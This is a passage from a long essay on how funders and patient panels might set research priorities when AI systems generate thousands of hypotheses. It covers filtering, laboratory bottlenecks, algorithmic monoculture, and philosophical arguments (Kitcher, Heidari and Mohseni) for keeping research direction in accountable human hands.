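The partnerships offer a rough guide to how far merging can shrink a list. The faecal incontinence and sepsis partnerships each received about 18 submissions for every summary question in their second survey, and the pulmonary fibrosis partnership received about 58. At those rates, 10,000 AI proposals would merge into roughly 170 to 550 questions, and a workshop with room for 26 would leave out 85% to 95% of them. That is lower than the 99.7% it would leave out without merging, but still well above the share partnerships leave out today.

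Merging may not shrink a list of AI proposals as much. Patients with the same illness repeat each other because they live with the same problems, whereas Co-Scientist already limits near-duplicates. Merging also takes staff time. If an information specialist needs 25 days to process 1,000 submissions and check them against existing reviews, 10,000 would take 250 days at the same pace. Without software, staff might not even be able to work out L.

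Staff can estimate how much new material remains without reading every proposal. They read proposals in random order and count how often each idea appears. The number of ideas that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of proposals read, approximates the chance that the next proposal will contain a new idea. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If 50 ideas have appeared only once in 500 proposals, that chance is about 10%. At 1%, staff could reasonably stop adding to the longlist, although the unread proposals might still contain a rare idea that matters a great deal to a few patients.

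L also depends on what the organisers count as one candidate. "How can doctors stop liver scarring?" is a single question for a patient panel, yet it could cover 5,000 hypotheses about particular drugs. A panel could discuss the question in 14 minutes and, in a sense, deal with all 5,000. So 10,000 AI hypotheses may not give a panel 10,000 things to discuss. Anyone who cites such a number as proof of overload should say what the unit is.

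The broader the unit people review, the more decisions they leave to someone else. If a panel backs research on liver scarring, someone still has to choose between a drug for early disease and one for patients who already have cirrhosis. Some funders have already struggled to turn a partnership's broad priorities into studies, and a heading that covered 5,000 hypotheses would leave far more room for mistakes.

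### When laboratories run out of capacity first

Even if the panel discussed every candidate, laboratories could not test most of them. In many fields, testing capacity is a tighter limit than review capacity.

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from a premise: AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. What would still hold science back? DeBardeleben names four things:

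- selecting questions that are worth pursuing
- physical access to experiments and observations
- validation, which means working out what claims the evidence supports
- institutions with the authority to act and the responsibility for what happens

DeBardeleben calls this change the "scarcity inversion", because reasoning becomes plentiful while these four things stay scarce. DeBardeleben accepts that AI capable enough to produce all those hypotheses would also make it easier to choose between them and check them. But the limit remains wherever a job needs something that reasoning cannot supply. For example, computing cannot reveal the result of a measurement that nobody has made, and a model cannot give itself public authority to spend a health budget.

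DeBardeleben's argument rests on a premise, and it favors national laboratories, whose expensive instruments become more valuable if DeBardeleben is right. But Codreanu's survey supports the part about experiments. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. Nearly a quarter said they were constrained by physical experimentation or data collection, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

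DeBardeleben also gives an invented example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut them to 40. The people running the programme choose six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to test two. At 26 a day, a committee could discuss all 40 in less than two days, so more meetings would not lead to more tests. However, nobody would have discussed the 9,960 compositions that the simulations ruled out.

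Organisers can find the tighter limit by comparing C with the number of candidates that laboratories can test, or the funder can pay for, in the same cycle. If a panel can discuss 26 candidates but the budget covers two, doubling the length of the workshop will not lead to more research, though it may help the panel make a better choice of which two to fund.

Choosing well matters more as laboratory time gets scarcer. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 candidates are worth pursuing. A laboratory that could test every candidate would find all 100, so it would gain little from filtering them first. A laboratory that can test only two, picked at random, has about a 2% chance of finding even one worth pursuing. If it picked those two from a filtered shortlist on which one candidate in four was worth pursuing, that chance would rise to 44%.

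In that calculation, deciding what is "worth pursuing" requires a judgment about significance. A funder could raise the share of successful experiments while moving further from what patients want, and the laboratory results would not show this.

DeBardeleben points out that selection happens twice, first when software allocates computing effort and again when a few proposals go forward to a facility or to human review. In this account, computers can search broadly because a mistake at the first stage wastes comparatively little, whereas a wasted slot on an instrument can't be recovered. An early mistake does little harm if it lets a bad candidate through, since someone can still catch it later. But a good candidate that the software drops may never get another chance, and that loss is just as large even if the search took little computing.

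A shortlist can also fail as a whole, because projects that each look plausible may all depend on the same mistaken assumption. This is more likely with room for two experiments than with room for 200, since a few of the 200 would probably test ideas that don't depend on it.

More laboratories would help, but they will not multiply as quickly as hypotheses. Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories but still describes them as expensive, early in development and suitable for only some fields. Robots also have to wait for cells to grow. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots can mostly do chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Cory-Wright notes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that verification in medicine can mean a clinical trial. Researchers testing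 a cirrhosis drug have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them, however quickly an AI system suggested the drug.

Scarce laboratory time also creates more work for the people who choose among proposals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) argues that scientists are unlikely to pay to test an AI-generated hypothesis unless they have good reason to expect a finding. Someone has to supply that reason. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that, in the short term, human experts could use their practical knowledge of the laboratory to remove some proposals and reorder the rest. This would save instrument time, but it would take up the time of people who already have too little for reviewing.

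Checking AI output already takes some of the time that using AI saves. Respondents to Codreanu's survey saved nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI. Of those who saved any time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three-quarters a week.

### Fields that can test ideas without a laboratory

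Pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science do not have to wait for laboratory work, such as growing a cell culture, because a computer can represent the problem, propose an answer and check it. The same is true of some machine learning research, since its experiments consist of running software. Codreanu told Gamble that such fields still have to pay for computing and large simulations, and need good data.

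One long-standing mathematical problem is to find the largest possible network in which no point has more than a set number of links and any point can reach any other within a set number of steps. Mathematicians keep a public table of the best networks for 126 combinations of the two limits. According to DeBardeleben, the table had gained 192 new records in 2026 by 7 October, across 80 of the combinations. The older records are incomplete, and the timing alone does not prove that AI caused the surge. But a computer can check a proposed network against both limits almost instantly, so nobody needs to ration the tests or decide which combinations to try first.

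OpenAI's release shows a similar change on a larger scale. Each result took about three hours of computing, so the company could try thousands of problems instead of choosing ten. It got results on roughly one problem in 11. Choosing problems carefully matters less when a failed attempt takes so little computing.

People still have to read the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians could not rely on a complete computer check for the remaining results, which number more than 200. Within four days of the release, OpenAI's record showed three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. One proof, on whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in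 fractions, is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release, so anyone checking it by hand has to read three papers.

A Lean proof establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it does not explain the idea behind the proof or show whether anyone should build on it. One mathematician spending a week on each of the 372 families would need more than seven years. Thang Luong, who led the development of a proof-writing system at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

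A cirrhosis charity is likely to run out of money for experiments before its panel runs out of time to review proposals. In mathematics, where no laboratory work slows the results, the people who can understand them run out of time first. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help mathematicians understand the major results, and someone will have to choose which results each one covers.

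## Finding the points at which software, in effect, makes the choice

Suppose the liver disease funder asks several AI systems for ideas and receives 30,000 proposals. Merging the duplicates leaves a longlist of 10,000. Software cuts this to a ranked shortlist of 50, and a panel of patients and doctors spends two days choosing ten. Nobody at the funder decided that software should set its priorities, but every step before the panel meets has a technical setting that involves a significance judgment.

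### From 30,000 proposals to ten priorities

A staff member starts the process by writing a prompt, which might ask for "ways to stop or reverse liver scarring" or for "research that would help people with liver disease". The narrower wording will produce few proposals about itching or late diagnosis, and the later steps cannot add them because they only merge, remove or reorder existing proposals. DeBardeleben compares this risk to one in genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by breeding from the best candidates so far and can settle too early on one type. The choice of model also matters. In experiments DeBardeleben cites, models with extra training produced hypotheses that an AI judge scored as more feasible but less novel than those from versions without it.

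To merge duplicates, software can turn each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combine proposals whose numbers are closer than a set threshold. At one threshold, "Which drugs relieve itching in cirrhosis?" and "Why does the itching get worse at night?" become a single question about itching, while 400 proposals to block different proteins involved in scarring may stay separate. If every line on the longlist had the same chance of reaching the shortlist, the protein proposals would fill two of the 50 places on average, and the itching question would have a 1 in 200 chance of appearing.

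People who merge questions by hand face the same choice. In a partnership on scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, one clinician asked about hip abduction shorts, worn at night by children with cerebral palsy. The James Lind Alliance lists this among the submissions behind one broad question about how best to prevent scoliosis. A patient panel can discuss the broad question more easily, but a specialist in cerebral palsy might not consider it the same question as the clinician's.

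The filter then needs criteria. Suppose an AI judge gives a new drug for scarring 0.9 for novelty and 0.9 for testability, and gives a trial of an itching treatment 0.4 and 0.6. The drug has the higher average, 0.90 to 0.50. The funder then adds a third criterion, benefit to today's patients, and the drug scores 0.2 on it while the itching trial scores 0.9. The drug's lead shrinks to 0.67 against 0.63. If the funder counts that benefit twice, the itching trial wins by 0.70 to 0.55.

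Some filters have no stated criteria that anyone could reweight. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity that funds health research in Spain and Portugal, uses AI to pick out weak grant applications before peer review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes three language models trained on the text of earlier applications and the scores that reviewers gave them. The models rely on statistical similarities to those applications, so they may flag a good proposal as weak because it is unusual.

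Someone also has to decide how many models must agree before an application is flagged. In the foundation's 2022 trial, which covered 546 applications, all three models flagged 116, at least two flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. The foundation required all three to agree because it considered wrongly removing a good application worse than sending a poor one to reviewers. A funder more worried about its reviewers' time could have required only one of the same models and flagged almost twice as many applications.

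A cutoff can also apply to each subject separately. According to CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* (2026), the foundation interviewed the 18 applicants with the highest expert scores in each of five areas. That was 15% of the 120 applicants in infectious diseases but less than 9% of the 208 in neuroscience. Even if equal numbers per area were chosen for administrative convenience, a single ranking could have produced a different mix of diseases.

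The last setting is the order in which the panel sees the 50 candidates. If the software's top-ranked candidates come first, the panel considers them while fresh, and a visible rank may influence people who are unsure. The Alliance shuffles a partnership's shortlist and labels each question with a letter, although the back of each card may show how patients and clinicians voted in the survey. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that nobody can observe whether a person really "chose" a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first.

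### How much is settled before the panel meets

Information theory offers a way to measure the narrowing. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that divides the possibilities in half. Picking one candidate out of eight takes three bits, because three such questions reduce eight to four, then two, then one. For a larger selection:

**Bits = log₂ (number of possible selections)**

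There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten candidates from 50, so specifying one choice takes about 33 bits. The number of ways to choose the 50 from 10,000 has 136 digits, so specifying that choice takes about 450 bits. About 93% of the total narrowing, measured in bits, therefore happens before the panel sees anything.

That figure includes picking the 40 candidates that the panel then turned down. Choosing the final ten directly from 10,000 would take about 111 bits. The panel supplies 33, which leaves 78, or 70%, for the filter. On this second measure, the faecal incontinence partnership did only about 35% of its narrowing between its second survey and its workshop, largely through the votes of 373 people.

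Both percentages leave out the prompt and the merging, since the calculation starts from a finished longlist. They also treat every selection as equally likely, which overstates the filter's contribution if many candidates are hopeless. Even if 9,000 of the 10,000 were so poor that anyone would drop them, choosing 50 from the remaining 1,000 would still take 282 bits, or 89% of the total.

Bits measure how far the options have been narrowed, not how much the narrowing matters. A filter that removed 9,950 nonsensical ideas would settle as many bits as one that removed 9,950 good ones, or as a lottery that removed 9,950 at random. A panel's choice between two excellent projects settles only one bit, though it could affect thousands of patients. The 93% shows how much the filter could influence the result. To find out how much it does, the funder has to change something and see what happens.

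### The swap test

The swap test compares how much the final ten priorities change with a different model or prompt and how much they change with a different panel. In principle, the funder changes the software, keeps the panel and counts how many of the ten priorities change. It then restores the original software, changes the panel and counts again. If changing the software replaces six priorities and changing the panel replaces two, the software has more influence over the result than the panel does.

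Some change is normal, because two panels may disagree and an AI system can give different answers to the same prompt. The important measure is how much variation a new model or prompt adds beyond what rerunning the old one produces.

The software could have the larger effect. Suppose a second model's shortlist shares only 20 of its 50 candidates with the first model's. If the panel's original ten choices were spread evenly over the first shortlist, six of them would be missing from the second, and the panel could not restore them through discussion.

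A filter can also change which proposals people review without changing which ones they choose, which is why the test is based on the final ten. In the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2023 call, some applications went to peer review because only one or two of the three models had flagged them for removal. Only one of these applications reached an interview, and it was not funded. A stricter voting rule would have removed more applications that year but none of the winners.

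This is good evidence that the voting rule mattered little in that call. It is weaker evidence that the filter was neutral, because the models had learned from the scores of the foundation's earlier reviewers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may agree closely with reviewers because it has copied their biases. Two models with similar training data could also pass a swap test by making the same mistakes, so the funder needs to swap in a model that is likely to disagree.

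### The objection that filtering is not new

Calculating bits for selection processes run by people would also show a lot of narrowing before the final meeting, so someone who has run a grant programme might find all this unremarkable. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* says that funders sometimes receive five, 25 or more than 100 proposals for every award. Programme officers reject applications as out of scope, information specialists merge questions, and scientists abandon most of their ideas before telling anyone. A partnership on stillbirth gave lower priority to questions that came from only one person or group, which put anyone with an unusual concern at a disadvantage.

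People are not reliably better at spotting the exceptions, either. In the 2022 trial, pairs of reviewers agreed to discard two applications that later won funding through the ordinary process. The models had flagged only one of them. Both applications described projects unlike those that usually succeed. Software at least applies a setting that someone can write down and change, whereas a scientist who privately drops an idea leaves no record.

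Funders have been cautious about letting AI judge the science. DORA, an organisation that promotes better research assessment, reports in *Navigating AI in Funding* (2026) that most funders in its discussion group prohibit AI in scientific triage. Several use it to match applications with assessors. Because assessors disagree, this could also affect which applications are funded. The prohibition may not last everywhere. *AI in Funding*, a page from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), describes projects at UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, to test AI for rejecting applications before review and for writing the reviews.

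The objection is right that a filter is not alarming in itself, but it is less convincing about scale. In the 2026 "la Caixa" call, 78 of 800 applications failed the first stage after an AI flagged them and two evaluators confirmed the flags. At least three experts assessed each of the 721 that went forward. About nine applications reached the experts for each one removed, whereas the filter in the liver example removes 199 candidates for each one the panel sees. If two people each spent five minutes on every one of the 9,950 discarded candidates, the work would take a combined 1,660 hours or so, or about 41 working weeks.

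A partnership's discarded questions are also easier to trace. Staff number each submission, the steering group confirms which ones are out of scope, and the Alliance asks partnerships to publish any questions they remove to shorten the list. A patient can therefore find out what happened to a question. Software could keep an even fuller record, but someone would need a reason to look at it. Rejected applicants have that reason, but an AI-generated candidate has no applicant, so probably nobody will complain if the filter wrongly discards it.

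Published totals help outsiders check a filter even when they cannot read the applications. CaixaResearch's figures by gender imply that about 11% of applications led by women dropped out at the first stage in 2026, compared with 9% of those led by men. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size in one year, but it would be a less likely explanation if the gap recurred year after year.

Someone also has to be accountable for which proposals are cut. DeBardeleben argues that each ranking rule needs an institutional owner and a record of how it changes, because a rule can shape an entire research programme. Heidari and Mohseni propose that a named person be accountable for each research question, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal. They prefer this to requiring a human to make the choice, because nobody could check whether that requirement had been met.

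Requiring a person to sign off on a decision may not be enough to stop software from, in effect, making it. Reviewers in the "la Caixa" trial worried that knowing an algorithm had flagged an application would prejudice them against it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues agree that reviewers have an incentive to go along with the algorithm, because they then avoid having to justify their own decision. But in the 2023 call, reviewers rescued 35 of the 98 applications that the models had flagged, so they were not approving every removal. Applicants still had no way to contest a removal, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider a major weakness.

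Human filters can also lack records and accountable owners, so those are reasons to manage any filter better. A problem more particular to software is that many organisations use the same few models. Two programme officers at different charities will usually have different blind spots, so one may like a question that the other rejects. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) observes that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own automated systems. A small patient charity would probably use the same commercial model as everyone else.

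Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. As a simplified example, suppose two liver charities use separate filters that each keep 90% of good questions. If the filters make independent mistakes, only 1% of good questions reach neither charity. If both charities then switch to one shared filter that keeps 95%, each does better individually, but 5% of good questions reach neither charity.

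How far this happens in practice depends on what the organisations share. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested the idea on standard datasets for studying algorithmic fairness and found that systems with the same training data reliably concentrated their rejections on the same individuals. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms on the basis of a quick analogy with farmers who all plant one crop, but finds the argument about lost information more compelling.

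These works mostly concern decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, so they do not show that shared models are already narrowing research priorities. Heidari and Mohseni cite more direct evidence that AI assistance makes ideas more similar and is associated with a narrower range of scientific topics. They add that more capable systems might counter this by varying their assumptions. DeBardeleben likewise suggests using several models that start from different assumptions. For now, the risk is plausible enough that a funder should find out which models similar funders use before picking one.

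### Whether volume forces the choice of values

The panel has time to discuss only 50 of the 10,000 candidates, so the funder has to filter out the other 9,950 and may have to let software do most of the filtering. The panel's limited time determines how many candidates must go, but not which ones.

The funder could even draw lots. Reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation suggested a lottery among applications that passed the initial screening. The foundation rejected the idea because about 30% of the applications reaching peer review were still immature, and a lottery might have funded some of them. That was a good reason to filter by quality, but the number of applications alone did not require it.

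The work of choosing values also grows much more slowly than the list. A group of patients and doctors can decide in one meeting whether benefit to today's patients should count double, and the discussion takes no longer for 10,000 candidates than for 100. Applying that decision to each candidate by hand becomes unmanageable as the list grows. A funder that accepts a system's default criteria because the list is long has handed over a decision its own people had time to make.

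Some value judgments remain after the panel sets its criteria. If the panel says that research should help underserved people, the software still has to interpret those words thousands of times. It might score a study of late diagnosis in rural areas above one on homeless people with cirrhosis, and the panel may never have considered how to compare them. There are too many of these smaller judgments for people to review, so the software makes them.

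To test how much the model influences the choice, a funder can use a version of the swap test that keeps the criteria fixed and changes only the model that applies them. If two models with different training produce nearly the same 50 candidates, the people who wrote the criteria probably made most of the choice. If the two shortlists have little in common, the criteria were too vague to determine the selection, and the funder's priorities depend on which model it happened to use.

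## Deciding which judgments people must make themselves

When two models produce different shortlists from the same criteria, a funder can write clearer criteria or leave more of the choice to its panel. It could also decide that one of the models chooses well and stop holding panels. Philip Kitcher meant his ideal of well-ordered science to give the public more say over research, but read literally, it seems to permit replacing panels with a model.

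### A deliberation that nobody has to hold

Dale Jamieson's review in Issues in Science and Technology describes how Kitcher imagines a group choosing a research agenda. Its members start out wanting different things from research. They learn what research could achieve and what other people need, and they revise their preferences as they try to reach a consensus. They agree on which problems they want research to address and how much each one matters. Impartial experts then estimate how likely research is to deliver what the group wants. A disinterested arbitrator uses the group's weights and the experts' estimates to draw up several agendas, and the group votes for the one that best reflects the community's wishes.

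A group discussing liver disease might give late diagnosis a weight of 40 out of 100, stopping the scarring 35 and relieving itching 25. Experts might put the chance of success at 50% for a project on diagnosis, 10% for a new drug to stop the scarring and 60% for an itching treatment. If the arbitrator multiplied each weight by the chance of success, diagnosis would score 20, itching 15 and the drug 3.5. One agenda might follow those scores closely, while another might set aside a fifth of the money for the drug, because nobody will find one if every funder avoids projects that are unlikely to succeed. The group votes between the agendas because the scores cannot determine which is better.

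Kitcher's deliberators are far better informed and more generous than any real panel. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, explains that they represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born. They broadly understand the available research, and each is dedicated to promoting what the others come to want.

Kitcher does not expect anyone to hold this discussion. He thinks imitating it across a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because dealings between real people are imperfect and costly. In his account, science is well ordered when scientists do the research the ideal group would have chosen, whatever institutions brought that about.

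An AI system might then make the discussion unnecessary. If it could predict which agenda the ideal group would vote for, a funder could follow the prediction without asking patients to attend a meeting, and the funder's research would be as well ordered as if the discussion had taken place.

Whether that is good enough depends on what makes a research agenda acceptable. Some people judge an agenda by its content, and others by how people arrived at it. Jamieson suspects that Kitcher blurs the two, because both have awkward consequences. Judging by content requires a list of good outcomes, which will be controversial, while judging by process means accepting results one dislikes. For instance, people could deliberate perfectly fairly and decide to give up particle physics to pay for a war on ageing.

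### Whether anyone could check the prediction

Larroulet Philippi classes Kitcher's ideal as an "ideal-answer", meaning that science should aim at the group's conclusions, not at its way of reaching them. Democracy, by contrast, is an "ideal-procedure", which doesn't specify who should govern until people have voted. Larroulet Philippi objects that nobody can find out what Kitcher's ideal-answer is.

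Kitcher's deliberators face a harder task than those imagined by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He simplified the question by giving his deliberators a short list of principles and assuming they all want the same basic goods. Philosophers still disagree about whether they would choose the principles he said they would. Kitcher's deliberators represent every interest in the world, and they must produce a complete list of research projects with a level of support for each.

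Critics of health research have long complained that only about 10% of its resources go to the diseases responsible for 90% of the world's disease burden. Kitcher claims to know that ideal deliberators would reject this allocation and adopt a "fair-share" principle, under which each disease receives research in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how hard it is to treat.

Larroulet Philippi replies that Kitcher's deliberators might equally well adopt a principle other than fair share. Suppose two liver diseases cause the same total suffering, but finding a treatment for one would cost twice as much as for the other. With a budget of £9 million, the fair-share principle gives each disease £4.5 million. A group that wanted the most benefit for its money would favour the disease with the cheaper research. One that thought both sets of patients had an equal claim to a treatment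 might spend £6 million on the costlier research and £3 million on the cheaper. If one disease mainly affected very poor people, the group might favour those patients whatever the cost. Kitcher's description of the deliberators doesn't rule out any of these choices.

Replacing the ideal deliberation with software poses a serious problem, because nobody could tell whether the software's predictions were accurate. A developer can check an election forecast against the vote count, but the ideal deliberation will never produce a result to check against.

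The developer could instead test the system on real panels, by hiding the results of some past priority setting partnerships and asking the system to predict them. This would be worth doing, because a system that predicted most top tens correctly could show a funder roughly what a workshop would conclude. But Larroulet Philippi argues that real panels are too unlike Kitcher's to show what his would decide, since no real group can represent everyone or devote itself to other people's wishes. The system would have learned to imitate the judgments of about 25 people, including their oversights.

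Another shortcut would be to stage the deliberation among AI models, but a funder should not assume that ten models would bring ten points of view. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 scientific papers and asked for new hypotheses. On the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, by a standard measure of diversity, while ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. On biology papers, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. The models were proposing hypotheses, though, not weighing one patient's needs against another's, and nobody had told them to argue from different positions, which might have made their hypotheses more varied.

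Larroulet Philippi's argument also creates a problem for human panels. If nobody knows what the ideal group would choose, nobody can show that a panel of patients and doctors comes closer to that choice than software does. Defenders of panels therefore need a reason to value them that doesn't depend on matching the ideal.

A funder can recognise improvements without knowing the ideal agenda. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can recognise less discrimination as more just without first picturing a perfectly just society. Similarly, a funder that has never heard from people with late-diagnosed cirrhosis can be fairly sure that hearing from them would help.

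### Whether a perfect prediction would settle the matter

Keren (2013) goes further in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, arguing that there is no good reason to adopt the ideal, even if someone could work out its verdicts. Most of the reasons people value democracy don't apply when the vote is imaginary. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public decisions improves citizens' characters. An imaginary vote doesn't do that, and it doesn't give anyone liberty or a share in governing themselves.

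Some people defend democracy because large groups tend to choose well. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its advantage grows with the size of the group. With 25 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. Keren accepts that an imaginary electorate could do even better, but points out that people are bad at predicting what it would decide. If people could get all the benefits of voting by predicting the result, that would be a strong argument against holding elections.

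AI challenges that point, because Keren was writing in 2013 about how well people can predict. Someone who thinks a machine can now predict the deliberation must either explain why its predictions shouldn't replace elections too or accept that a real vote provides something a prediction lacks.

Keren does not endorse citizen panels, though. People have some right to spend their own money and time on the research they choose. Scientists who devote their lives to questions whose answers would have no practical use have more at stake in those questions than anyone else, so a principle that counts everyone's welfare equally might give them more say. Keren doubts that any procedure, including an actual vote or a committee of experts, is guaranteed to give the correct agenda.

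Keren would keep the ideal deliberation as a warning sign. If a funder has reason to think that well-informed, considerate people would reject its agenda, it should look again at whose interests it has left out. An AI prediction could serve the same purpose. A charity planning to spend everything on drugs might ask an AI system how patients would respond. If it predicted anger about itching, the charity could talk to patients who have that symptom, without treating the prediction as a decision.

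### What public trust requires

In *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, Irzık and Kurtulmus acknowledge that these criticisms are strong and consider what real deliberation can do. They examine when people have good grounds to trust what scientists tell them. In what they call basic trust, people have good reason to think that a claim comes from reliable research and that the scientists have reported it honestly. Enhanced trust also requires that the scientists have weighed the risks of being wrong as the public would, and that the public has good reason to believe they did.

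They compare this with asking for investment advice. A qualified adviser who enjoys taking risks may be worth hearing, but a cautious person would sensibly invest only part of their money on that advice. If an equally qualified adviser were also cautious, following the advice in full would make sense. Shared values matter only where public welfare is at stake, so they don't matter in research on how stars form.

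Irzık and Kurtulmus write about whether to believe scientific claims, but their two conditions also fit well with choosing which questions to study. A patient deciding whether to trust a charity's research agenda will care whether the charity weighed the alternatives as patients would, and will need some reason to think it did. An AI system might meet the first condition but fail the second if it reflected patients' values perfectly but gave them no way of knowing that.

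The conditions allow some use of software. If a system had agreed with patient panels year after year, the published record would be a reason to rely on it. But someone would have to keep holding panels to compile that record and to notice if the system's judgments began to differ from the patients'.

Kitcher's practical suggestion is a form of deliberative polling, James Fishkin's method in which a representative group of citizens studies an issue before giving its opinion. In Kitcher's version, experts explain the scientific consensus, other people challenge it, and the experts reply until they have resolved the citizens' doubts. The citizens then report to the wider public. Irzık and Kurtulmus think this comes close to indoctrination unless the organisers change it. They want experts who have no conflicts of interest, whose credentials the citizens can see, and who come from varied social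 backgrounds. They also want the experts to listen, and to change their minds when the citizens make a good point.

The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers watched syphilis progress untreated in African American men from 1932 to 1972, is a warning about participation without power. Several African American medical professionals helped run the study but had very little power over it. People from affected groups need influence over decisions as well as a place on the panel. If software removes every question about itching before a patient joins, that patient has no influence over whether the panel discusses it.

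### The case for keeping direction in human hands

Heidari and Mohseni answer the strongest form of the argument for machine choice. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer errors and less bias, so their case should hold however much the models improve. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is for people, as a community, to gain a lasting understanding of the world and use it for human ends. An archive of correct findings would not achieve this if nobody could explain them.

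They derive two requirements from this aim. The first, human understanding, is that researchers may delegate a task only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and keeps the skills to do so. The second, human direction, is that accountable people decide which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. Public institutions and the communities that research affects have authority over its goals, priorities and uses, and researchers over hypotheses, methods and interpretation.

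The boundary between these groups is not sharp. How much evidence to demand before recommending a liver drug depends on how bad it would be to recommend a useless or harmful one, so the choice is not purely technical. Heidari and Mohseni say that the two groups sometimes need to make such choices together.

They then consider the objection that a perfect AI would know what people value, so it could choose the research questions. They grant the premise, and even welcome AI that combines people's preferences and proposes agendas. But they deny that values are fixed facts to be discovered. Communities form their values partly by deliberating, and an AI's choice would bypass that process even if the choice was right.

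Their analogy is an election. If an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the name would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Heidari discloses that the AI model Claude drafted the analogy's wording from her ideas and that she then edited it. That fits the paper's standard, since she put her name to the argument and has to answer for it.

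The analogy is persuasive about authority, but it makes present arrangements look more representative than they are. Every adult citizen can usually vote in a national election, whereas a priority setting partnership ends with about 25 people deciding in a room, and most of the patients affected have never heard of the partnership. A panel's members were open to persuasion and had to give reasons to people who disagreed, which gives the panel some authority, but much less than a parliament has.

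Evidence that discussion changes people's minds, as it may have done at the sepsis workshop, does not support the reply against a perfect predictor, which would foresee those changes too. The reply works only for someone who thinks people should govern their own affairs even when a machine could predict the result, and not for someone who cares only about how many patients recover.

Heidari and Mohseni give another reason that such a person might accept. People who choose for themselves provide a check independent of the system whose proposals they are judging. That check is worth having as long as nobody can confirm that an AI shares human aims without using more AI. They admit that this reason would be weaker if someone solved the problem and could prove it.

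Several of their other replies are more about understanding than direction. Scientists have always depended on other people's expertise, but a human expert can answer questions and risks their reputation by being wrong. Science has also lost understanding before. Few physicists, for example, can derive every result their instruments rely on. But some specialist or toolmaker usually still understood the steps that other scientists didn't, whereas AI can take over a whole line of research, including the checks, without anyone understanding it.

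They leave open whether AI systems might one day count as members of the scientific community. For now, the community can't hold an AI system responsible the way it can a person. If that changed, they say, the wider community would have to decide how to share the job of setting research directions with AI systems.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that people don't have to deliberate about everything, which is their most useful point for a busy funder. They think research can work like a legislature, which saves full debate for important decisions. People should deliberate about research priorities and the meaning of major findings, but they can delegate many routine choices. They must still set the standards for judging AI proposals, be able to give their reasons for adopting a proposal, have real authority to reject one, and be open about it when they overrule one.

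### What it costs to wait for people

Cirrhosis kills 1.4 million people each year. If a drug would prevent 1% of those deaths and a panel delayed it by three months, about 3,500 people would die who might have lived. Anyone who insists on human deliberation has to take those deaths seriously.

Heidari and Mohseni answer part of this. Doctors can use a treatment once trials show that it works, before anyone understands why, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. In extreme cases, researchers could even hand the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI. Heidari and Mohseni set four conditions for this urgent-need track:

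- the stakes are exceptional
- the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, agree to it through a democratic process
- the researchers disclose that they have set understanding aside
- the results go to the front of the queue for later work to understand them

The track suspends only the requirement for understanding. People would still decide what the research is for in an emergency, so the track does not shorten the deliberation.

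The number of lives lost to that deliberation depends on what else is holding the work up. A panel that meets while the laboratory is booked for another project delays nothing. A charity that refused to fund any research until an 18-month partnership had finished could do real harm, but it could avoid most of that harm by funding one round under its existing priorities in the meantime. The estimate of 3,500 deaths also assumes that the project would have been the same without the panel. If patients steered the money towards something that saved more lives, the extra lives saved might make up for those lost to the delay.

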